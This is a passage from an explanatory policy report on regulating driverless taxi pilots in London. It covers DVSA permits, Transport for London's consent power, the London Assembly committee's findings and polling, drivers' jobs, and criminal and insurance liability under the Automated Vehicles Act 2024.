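Normally, DVSA must give the holder and the local licensing authority notice of its reasons and consider their replies before it acts. In an urgent case, it can suspend the permit immediately and hear from them afterwards. It can't use the urgent procedure to withdraw a permit, which seems fair because a suspension already takes the cars off the road.

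DVSA has few penalties milder than suspending the service. It can add conditions or shrink the service area, but the government won't introduce fines until the full Act is in force. For a minor but persistent fault, such as stopping in yellow box junctions, a fine would often be more proportionate than suspension.

A company that disagrees with a DVSA decision can ask for a review within 28 days, but DVSA carries out the review itself. One technology developer objected that this isn't independent, and another noted that the Law Commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal. The government considers an internal review proportionate for early pilots. That is defensible while there are only a few temporary permits, but a company with hundreds of cars and a five-year permit will want an independent body to hear its appeal.

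## Transport for London's consent

DVSA can't grant a permit for a taxi-like driverless service in London unless TfL consents. TfL makes one yes-or-no decision on each application, within six weeks. It doesn't seem to have had to make one yet. Wright (2026) reported on 15 October, in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, that none of the three prospective operators (Uber with Wayve, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to DVSA.

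The London Assembly's Transport Committee thinks the city should have more power than a single veto, while the government and the industry want the main decisions to stay at the national level.

### How the six weeks work

In its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government encourages companies to approach TfL well before they apply. These early talks have no time limit, and the company can change its plans in response to what it hears. The formal process then has four steps:

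1. The company sends its application to DVSA, which starts to assess it.
2. Once DVSA is content that the application can proceed, it asks TfL for consent.
3. TfL answers yes or no within six weeks. If it refuses, it must give written reasons.
4. If TfL consents, DVSA finishes its assessment and decides whether to grant the permit. If TfL refuses, the application ends.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authority is treated as consenting if it doesn't respond within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. The six weeks include the day of the request, so if DVSA asked for consent on Monday 4 January 2027, TfL would have until the end of Sunday 14 February to refuse.

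A company has no specific right of appeal against a refusal, but it can dispute the decision through TfL's internal procedures. It could presumably also seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body acted lawfully, or change its plans and reapply.

DVSA separately consults the police, the other emergency services and the traffic authorities, none of which has a veto in that role. In London the traffic authorities include the boroughs, which run most of the streets, and TfL, which runs many of the main roads. TfL therefore has two roles in the process. Its consent must be a yes or no, but DVSA also considers its views as a traffic authority when deciding which conditions to attach to a permit.

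### What TfL can and can't control

Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the Assembly committee that TfL can't put conditions on a permit because it doesn't issue the permit. She added that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

TfL has most of its influence before the formal request for consent. For example, it could tell a company that it will refuse any application for more than 30 cars, or for a service that stops on certain bus routes. If the company amends its application to match, the limits become part of the service that TfL consents to, and DVSA won't change that service while it finishes its assessment. The company also needs TfL's consent again to add vehicles later. TfL therefore already has something close to a power to limit each company's fleet during the pilots.

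TfL can't withdraw its consent. If the 30 cars blocked buses every evening, TfL could complain to DVSA, and the boroughs and TfL could issue the same penalty charges as for any other car. But only DVSA could shrink or suspend the service. It would have to consider TfL's views before varying or withdrawing the permit, but TfL couldn't make it act. Promises a company makes to get TfL's consent, such as weekly data on where its cars stop, may be hard to enforce unless DVSA writes them into the permit.

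This gives TfL a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Wrongly refusing would delay a service, but after wrongly consenting TfL would have to persuade another body to fix the problem. A power to withdraw consent might make TfL more willing to give it.

### What TfL may consider

The Act sets no criteria for consent. The guidance suggests factors to consider, including the service area, pick-up points, number and type of cars, hours, accessibility, and how the service would fit with public transport. It also suggests considering what the cars do between trips, such as driving around empty, parking or using public chargers. The owner of a driverless car pays no driver's wages while it circles, so circling may be cheaper than parking.

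The list also includes local transport policy, which in London means the Mayor's Transport Strategy. The London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026), the committee's call for evidence, highlighted three of the strategy's aims: cutting traffic by 10–15%, having 80% of trips made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and eliminating deaths and serious injuries on London's transport network (Vision Zero).

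A pilot would barely affect traffic. At the 40,000 miles a year per car assumed earlier, 15 cars would account for about 0.003% of the miles driven in London. Ten thousand cars would account for about 2%, which matters when the goal is a cut of 10–15%. How many of those miles are extra depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi trip that replaces a minicab trip adds little traffic, but one that replaces a bus trip adds the whole trip and the empty miles driven before it. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles empty.

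TfL therefore can't learn much about congestion by watching traffic around a small pilot. It could learn more by having the company ask passengers after each trip how they would otherwise have travelled. CILT(UK)'s *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* reports that Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL, told the committee that driverless services could contribute to the Mayor's strategy if the regulation is right. How passengers would otherwise have travelled is probably the most important thing to know before writing that regulation.

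### Can TfL leave road safety to the VCA?

The guidance says that TfL does not have to assess whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, because the VCA does that. This division is useful because the VCA can audit the company and run its own tests, and because a company doesn't have to defend the same software to every council in England.

TfL can't ignore road danger altogether, because the guidance invites it to consider the Mayor's strategy, which includes Vision Zero. According to a statement in TaxiPoint, TfL has also repeatedly told the government that the rules for automated vehicles must support Vision Zero.

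The VCA compares the car with a competent and careful driver, but TfL's Vision Zero goal concerns the total number of people hurt, which also depends on how much driving there is. Suppose 10,000 robotaxis drive 400 million miles a year, with half of those miles replacing human driving and half new. If the robotaxis injured people at the average British rate, the new miles would add about 75 injuries a year. The total would stay the same only if the robotaxis injured half as many people per mile as the drivers they replaced. A car could therefore deserve to pass the VCA's assessment while a large service using it moved London further from Vision Zero.

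In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a transport writer and long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, makes the related objection that the companies define safety too narrowly, as avoiding collisions. He argues that if their cars attract people away from public transport, those people will be at greater risk of an accident. He also calls the safety claims of Waymo and others "flimsy in the extreme", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's crash record. His point about public transport doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very safe car may be more dangerous than a bus.

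TfL can ask how many miles the service will add, whether passengers will open doors into cycle lanes, and what happens when a car hesitates outside a hospital, all without examining the software. If it instead refused consent because it thought the software drove badly, after the VCA had found otherwise, the company would probably have a better chance of overturning the decision in court. The guidance doesn't forbid TfL to consider the quality of the driving, but TfL would need evidence at least as good as the VCA's.

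TfL might also have to decide whether to consent before it knows if the car has passed the VCA's examination. DVSA can work on a permit application while the VCA is still examining the car, and nothing in the published procedure seems to stop it from asking for TfL's consent during that time. It would be sensible for DVSA to wait to ask until the VCA has at least finished reviewing the safety case, and to give TfL a summary of the result.

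### The promised guidance

As of early December 2026, TfL is not known to have published its guidance on consent, which it was still drafting in October. Wright expected the guidance to cover matters such as fleet numbers and areas of operation, and to draw on the committee's recommendations.

TfL's published documents are much more general. In 2019 it issued a statement on automated vehicles and guidance for trials in London. A later statement mentions the 2024 Act but says it is still uncertain which vehicle designs and types of service companies will prefer. Uber and Wayve could not learn from these documents how many cars TfL would accept, or where.

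TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told the London Assembly that the cars would have to follow London's rules, and Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, called their benefits "unproven", as OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* reported.

A company could legally apply while the guidance is still missing, and once DVSA had asked for consent, TfL would have to answer within the six weeks. But TfL might refuse for a reason the company could have dealt with earlier. Guidance would help most if it contained numbers, such as the largest acceptable share of empty miles or the longest acceptable wait for a wheelchair-accessible car. These would also make it easier for TfL to defend a refusal.

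### The London Assembly committee's report

The London Assembly's Transport Committee published its report on 12 October, with a press release titled *DfT v TfL* (2026). The committee had heard from operators, taxi and minicab representatives, TfL, the Department for Transport, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. The Assembly scrutinises the Mayor and TfL but can't give or refuse consent.

The committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome these services. It found considerable uncertainty about whether the claimed benefits were real and whether they would help with the Mayor's targets. Its doubts included American safety data, wheelchair access, emergencies and congestion. Caroline Russell, the chair, wrote in the foreword that driverless cars might be convenient but could also delay buses or "snarl up a busy junction".

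The committee wants TfL's guidance to include:

- strict safety standards;
- plans for accessibility and passenger safety;
- closer arrangements between operators, the police and the other emergency services;
- extensive data sharing, including compulsory monitoring of empty miles.

It also wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits once the full Automated Vehicles Act is in force. It regards the present system as a temporary arrangement for small trials, according to EconoTimes.

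The committee is asking for evidence that is hard to get without a pilot. Supervised driving could show how often the cars hesitate or block a street, but not how passengers would behave with nobody else in the car. A few dozen driverless cars would produce some of the missing evidence with little risk of worsening congestion. They could still hurt someone, so this argument supports a small pilot only if the VCA is satisfied with the car.

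The committee also questioned whether private robotaxis are the best use of the technology. It thinks London should start from its transport problems and ask which ones driverless vehicles could help solve. A shared shuttle between an outer London estate and the nearest station might do more for the Mayor's targets than another way to travel across Soho. On 3 December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport. That model would need a vehicle and someone to pay for it, whereas Uber and Wayve are offering to run their own service.

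Wolmar welcomed the report and went further, predicting that driverless cars will prove unworkable in London. He gives the example of Holborn station, where crowds cross the road all day and, he thinks, a cautious car would never get through. He also describes cycling past a test car stuck in a one-way street because it couldn't determine whether a parking car was in its way. One such incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but the companies could settle that question by publishing how long their cars spend stopped when the road is clear.

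### What Londoners told YouGov

YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults in London online between 12 and 19 June 2026 and weighted the results to represent the city's adult population. The Greater London Authority published the full answers in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose their use in London? | Strongly support 7, tend to support 22, neither 23, tend to oppose 19, strongly oppose 23, don't know 6 |
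| How likely would you be to use one? | Very likely 7, fairly likely 22, fairly unlikely 22, very unlikely 39, don't know 11 |
| Would you trust the companies with your personal data? | A great deal 2, a fair amount 15, not very much 34, not at all 39, don't know 10 |
| What are your main concerns? (up to three) | Response to unexpected situations 48, road danger 41, technical failure 39, no human driver 28, new and not fully tested 28, job losses 25, hacking 13, cost 12, privacy 7, congestion 6, other 1, don't know 2, none 4 |

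In total, 42% were opposed and 29% in favour. With a random sample of this size, chance could shift each figure by about three points, so it is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap. Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, private renters and people in inner London were among those more in favour. Women were more worried about road danger, and disabled people were more worried about how the cars would respond to unexpected events.

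In the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" and said TfL and the Department for Transport should take it seriously. They should, but the survey took place almost three months before the public could ride even in a supervised car, and opinion could move either way once people have used the cars or been held up by one in traffic. It would be worth asking the same questions again and including people who have taken a supervised ride.

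Only 6% included congestion, one of the committee's main concerns, among their three choices. It could still be important, because people can't easily foresee the traffic that a large fleet would cause. Wright suggests that Londoners seem to support the committee's approach, but YouGov didn't ask who should issue permits or whether there should be a fleet limit.

### Drivers' jobs

London has about 100,000 private hire drivers, according to *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a petition by the IWGB, a union that represents some of them. The union wants the Mayor and Lord to stop the rollout, and argues that technology companies would profit at the expense of drivers who often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. Private hire drivers told the committee they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. In October, GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are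 'not left behind'* also called on TfL to protect drivers from being left behind.

The number of jobs at risk depends on the size of the fleet. At an average of 10 mph, a car that covers 110 miles a day is moving for 77 hours a week, about the combined hours of two full-time drivers. Fifteen driverless cars would do the work of about 30 drivers, and 10,000 would do the work of about 20,000. Some of their trips would be new, so fewer drivers than that would lose their work, but many others might earn less because of the competition.

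The government also expects the industry to create jobs. Wolmar says that Heidi Alexander, Transport Secretary under Keir Starmer, put the number at 38,000 by the middle of the next decade, without explaining how this would happen. Even if that is right, it doesn't cancel out the losses, because the new jobs may go to different people, such as an engineer in Cambridge rather than a minicab driver in Newham who has lost work.

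The committee wants TfL to plan for retraining and redeployment and to seek funding for a fair transition. That seems better than permanently refusing consent, which would preserve the jobs by denying passengers a service that might be cheaper or safer. The Act doesn't limit what TfL can consider, so TfL may be able to take jobs into account, but the government's list of suggested considerations doesn't mention them. A refusal based only on protecting existing drivers might therefore be open to challenge.

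### National or local control

Connick told the committee that the government favours a national permit for reasons of consistency and expertise. Ministers will keep the division of roles under review as services grow. The industry mostly agrees. techUK wants local authorities to deal with service questions once the car has national safety approval, and TfL's guidance to match that of other authorities. BusinessLDN (2026), a business group, asked for a clear route to market so that London can become a world leader. Waymo said in September that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent".

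The need for consistent safety standards is a weaker argument against the committee's proposal than it seems, because the APS permit doesn't decide whether a car can drive itself. The VCA could still decide that if TfL issued the permits. The government expects permit terms after 2027 to focus on matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, and TfL already regulates passenger safety and accessibility for minicabs.

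A better argument for a national permit is that it partly spares a company from having to run its service under different rules in every area. The company still needs consent from each licensing authority whose area a taxi-like service would cover.

A limit on fleet size could protect whichever robotaxi company arrived first in London. New York capped its yellow taxis for decades, and the right to operate one eventually cost more than $1 million, which made it harder for new operators to enter the business. TfL could reduce this risk by reviewing the limit regularly and linking it to measured congestion and miles driven without passengers.

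Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London and chair of TfL, wants TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles. According to EconoTimes, the *Guardian* reported on 1 November that he was lobbying for these powers and had raised the possibility of a cap. He cited congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The newspaper gave no figure for the cap and no timetable.

The national government may be more open to local control than it was. Wright reports that ministers under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, seem uneasy about the pace of the rollout, and expects the case for local control to appeal to Burnham because he favours devolution. However, the government is not known to have answered the committee's report, and it last said, in June, that it had no plans to change the roles.

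Giving TfL the power to suspend a service or reduce its fleet would fix the worst weakness in the present arrangement without transferring responsibility for the whole permit. Either change would probably need new legislation, because the Act gives these powers to a national authority. If Uber and Wayve apply before the full Act comes into force in late 2027, TfL will most likely still only be able to give or refuse consent.

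## Who is legally responsible for the driving, before and after the operator leaves

On a supervised ride, the operator is legally the driver even while the software is driving, so prosecutors can charge them if the car breaks the law. In a driverless pilot, an insurer would have to compensate anyone the car injured, but probably nobody would be guilty of a driving offence. The rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to take effect in the second half of 2027, will make companies accountable to a regulator for how their cars drive. A company with approval for a pilot will then need further approvals to continue.

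An invented crash shows the differences. A Wayve car drives through a red light at 20 mph and breaks a cyclist's leg.

| | Supervised ride | Driverless pilot | Full Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in law | The operator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who could face prosecution for the driving | The operator | Probably nobody | Nobody, but a regulator can penalise the companies |
| What the cyclist must prove to get compensation | That someone was at fault | That the car caused the crash while driving itself | The same as in a pilot |

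### The operator as driver

The Department for Transport expects a safety driver to be liable for what the car does "as a driver under current legislation". The usual penalty for passing a red light is £100 and three points on the driving licence. Because the cyclist has a broken leg, prosecutors might also charge the operator with causing serious injury by careless driving, which carries up to two years in prison. TfL could review the operator's minicab licence too.

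For the more serious charge, prosecutors would have to show that the operator fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. That standard is hard to apply to someone who was only supervising. An operator who waits to see whether the car will brake for the light may have less than a second to step in. A court might decide that a careful operator would have taken over sooner, or that nobody could have reacted in time. No British court is known to have ruled on this.

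In Reeds' *Driverless Cars and the Future of Criminal Liability*, a motoring solicitor suggests that a person at the wheel of an automated car might plead "special reasons", which asks the court not to impose the usual points or ban on someone who is technically guilty. She expects courts to distinguish reasonable reliance on an approved system from blind reliance on technology. A Wayve operator would struggle to argue reasonable reliance, because the operator's job is to not rely on the software. The operator would have a stronger argument if there had been no time to react, but would need the car's logs to prove it. Wayve would presumably hold those logs, and it has an interest in whether the software or the operator is blamed.

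A Wayve test car has run a red light in London, apparently without hurting anyone. According to PHTM, Wayve said that "the more appropriate action would have been to manually take over the vehicle". That is correct under current law, but it treats a software mistake as a failure by the person supervising it. Steve McNamara of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association asked who would be "responsible for the points". The operator is responsible while there is one on board.

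It can seem unfair to punish an employee for a machine's error, especially when the company chose the software, the training and the length of the shifts. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Holding operators responsible gives them a strong reason to pay attention, but it is much easier to defend when the operator was looking at a phone than when an attentive operator had less than a second to react. If the company knew that its cars sometimes missed red lights and sent them out anyway, prosecuting the company under health and safety law would be a better response.

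The operator is unlikely to have to pay the cyclist personally. The car's insurer would normally pay, and an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence. The cyclist still has to show that someone was at fault, which is usually simple when a car has run a red light. Here, though, the insurer could argue that the operator had no chance to prevent the crash. The cyclist might then have to prove that Wayve was negligent or that its system was defective, which would take longer and require technical experts.

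### How the insurer pays in a driverless pilot

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 largely removes this problem for cars that the Transport Secretary has listed as able to drive themselves. The insurer is directly liable for an accident that a listed car causes while driving itself, which gives victims "a clear and single point of contact for compensation", as Hendy (2025), a transport minister, wrote in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. For the cyclist, a claim would have three steps:

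1. She claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car caused the crash while it was driving itself, but not that anyone was negligent.
2. The insurer can reduce the payment if she was partly to blame. If her injury is worth £40,000 and she was 25% responsible because she was riding at night without lights, she gets £30,000.
3. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible for the failure.

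The third step could be slow, because someone has to find out why a neural network missed a red light. Several parties may also share responsibility. In City AM's *Waymo’s driverless taxi UK rollout puts legal system to the test*, Andrew Sanderson, a transport lawyer, mentions software developers, manufacturers, fleet operators and even infrastructure providers. An infrastructure provider might be responsible if a tree had been hiding the traffic light. The cyclist doesn't have to wait for the insurer to settle who was responsible.

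Before a pilot starts, officials check that the company's insurance covers this liability. The Department for Transport also wants the policy to specify what the cars will do and how long the pilot will last, so the insurer can't later claim it believed it was insuring ordinary minicabs.

Nobody has yet tested these rules in a real claim. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list had no cars on it, and the government is not known to have added any since. Wayve's supervised cars aren't on the list, so the insurer's special duty doesn't apply to them.

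### Who could face prosecution during a pilot

The offences of running a red light and careless driving apply to a person who drives, and nobody drives in a driverless pilot. A remote assistant who only gives advice isn't driving, and neither is the passenger.

The Department for Transport tells the emergency services that liability "may fall to the piloting organisation", and that investigators will have to establish this case by case. It doesn't say what offence the organisation would have committed. When a camera catches a moving traffic offence, it advises sending a penalty charge notice to the car's registered keeper, probably the company. That works for stopping in a yellow box junction, which is a civil matter in London. But the police normally handle red-light offences, and they ask the registered keeper to name the driver. With a driverless car, the company would have nobody to name.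 The department refers police officers who want to issue a ticket to their own force's procedures.

Prosecutors could still look at what the company did before the crash. Health and safety law might apply if the company had released software that had failed in-house red-light tests, and prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter if the cyclist had died. Both would require evidence of failings by the company as well as a fault in the car. If the company had tested the software properly and the fault was new, there might be no crime.

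Jonathan Smart, a partner at the law firm Shoosmiths, told the Law Gazette in 2025 that very little of the 2024 Act was in force and that detailed regulations still had to fill gaps, including on liability. Part 5, which covers passenger permits, has since come into force, but it doesn't make anyone the driver. Gardner (2026), also of Shoosmiths, says pilot applicants must be able to take responsibility for safety, operation and regulatory compliance. This requirement makes it clearer whom regulators should hold to account, but it doesn't create a driving offence that the company could commit.

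TaxiPoint's *A LEVEL PLAYING FIELD* sets out the taxi trade's complaint that a cabbie who runs a red light risks points and eventually their livelihood, while a fleet might treat the fine as a business expense. This underestimates DVSA's powers, since it could suspend the permit and take every car off the road. But TaxiPoint is right that nobody has published a threshold for doing so. A driver who gets 12 points within three years, the equivalent of four red lights, normally loses their licence for at least six months. It would make sense to set a fleet's threshold in offences per mile, because a fleet drives much further than one person does.

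### The two companies responsible under the full Act

When the rest of the Act is in force, a driverless car will need an authorised self-driving entity and a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. A "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to take control of a car while it drives itself.

The self-driving entity will probably be the company that developed the driving system or built the car. According to *Automated passenger service permits*, the guidance for local authorities, this entity must ensure that the car meets the self-driving standards and continues to meet them. The no-user-in-charge operator, which is a company and not a person in the car, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during journeys, and for day-to-day matters such as maintenance.

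In the hypothetical crash, the self-driving entity would be responsible for the software misreading the light. If the software had missed the light because depot staff had left mud on a camera, the no-user-in-charge operator might be responsible. One company can have both roles. Wayve would be an obvious choice for the self-driving entity and Uber could be the operator, but neither has said who would take which role in London.

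The regulator could order a company to fix the fault or make amends for it, fine the company, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) also says that prosecutors could charge either company if it misled regulators about safety or ignored a formal notice. In an answer reproduced in TaxiPoint's *What happens if an autonomous vehicle causes death or serious injury*, roads minister Simon Lightwood called this a "duty of candour" that will also apply to senior managers. The offence can be more serious if someone has died or been seriously injured.

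A company could therefore commit a crime by lying about the red light, but not simply because its car ran it. The offence would cover conduct like Cruise's false report after the San Francisco crash. A regulator can order a company to correct software that is driving many other cars, which punishing one person would not do. Some victims will still find it unsatisfying that a person could go to prison for driving that would bring a company only a fine. Separate inspectors, modelled on those who investigate air and rail accidents, will look for the causes of crashes without assigning blame, so people may speak to them more openly than to the police.

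Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person at the wheel of an authorised car (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Wayve's operators can't claim this protection now. In a few years, a user-in-charge could be legally blameless when an authorised car runs a red light, an offence that would put points on an operator's licence today. The difference is reasonable because the user-in-charge will no longer be legally required to watch for the software's mistakes.

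### The safety principles and the rules still to come

The Transport Secretary will use a statement of safety principles to decide whether a car can travel safely without a human driver. The Department for Transport's June draft has ten principles. The first is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Others cover controlling the car, anticipating hazards, adapting to the road and the weather, behaving predictably, and taking care around cyclists and other vulnerable people.

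Running the red light would clearly go against the first principle, but the car wouldn't necessarily lose its authorisation over one offence. The department says it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. The statement is mainly for deciding whether to authorise a car, though the department suggests the regulator could also use it when deciding whether to investigate or impose a sanction. After the cyclist's crash, the regulator should mainly consider how likely the same software is to do the same thing again.

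The final version hasn't appeared. ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The wider rules are less advanced. The government asked for evidence on authorisation, operator licensing, insurance and sanctions between December 2025 and March 2026. It had not responded by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), and no later response is known. It must still consult on the details of the authorisation process.

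From 7 January 2027, a new rule will let companies use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" in marketing to end users only for cars that are listed or authorised. Wayve's supervised cars are neither, so if passengers count as end users, Uber and Wayve will have to stop advertising their supervised trips as "autonomous rides".

### Why a pilot approval won't be the last one

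The full Act replaces listing with authorisation, so a car that has passed the pilot process will have to qualify again. The company that oversees its journeys will need a licence, and the service will still need an APS permit.

Section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will also make it an offence to use a vehicle on the road when nobody is in a position to control it, unless an authorised self-driving feature is switched on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. The offence also covers anyone who causes or permits such use, so it could apply to individual managers. People have a defence if they didn't know the vehicle was unauthorised and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know.

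An 18-month permit granted in March 2027 would last until September 2028, but the new offence might take effect in late 2027. A company already running a pilot could then have a valid permit and still be breaking the law. The government presumably doesn't intend this, and it could let existing pilots continue while officials consider the companies' applications for authorisation. The government is not known to have published any such arrangement.

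Some of the work for a pilot should carry over. The driving competencies that the VCA and DVSA developed for special orders are also supposed to help with authorisation, and a good safety case will still have some value. But the self-driving entity will also have to show that it is of good repute and financially sound, and the operator will have to meet licensing requirements that the government hasn't yet settled. If Uber and Wayve get their pilot approvals only in the summer of 2027, they might have to start applying again within months.

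The new offence wouldn't apply to supervised rides, because the person at the wheel is in a position to control the car. If authorisation came late, Uber and Wayve could probably put operators back in the seats and keep carrying passengers under private hire licences.
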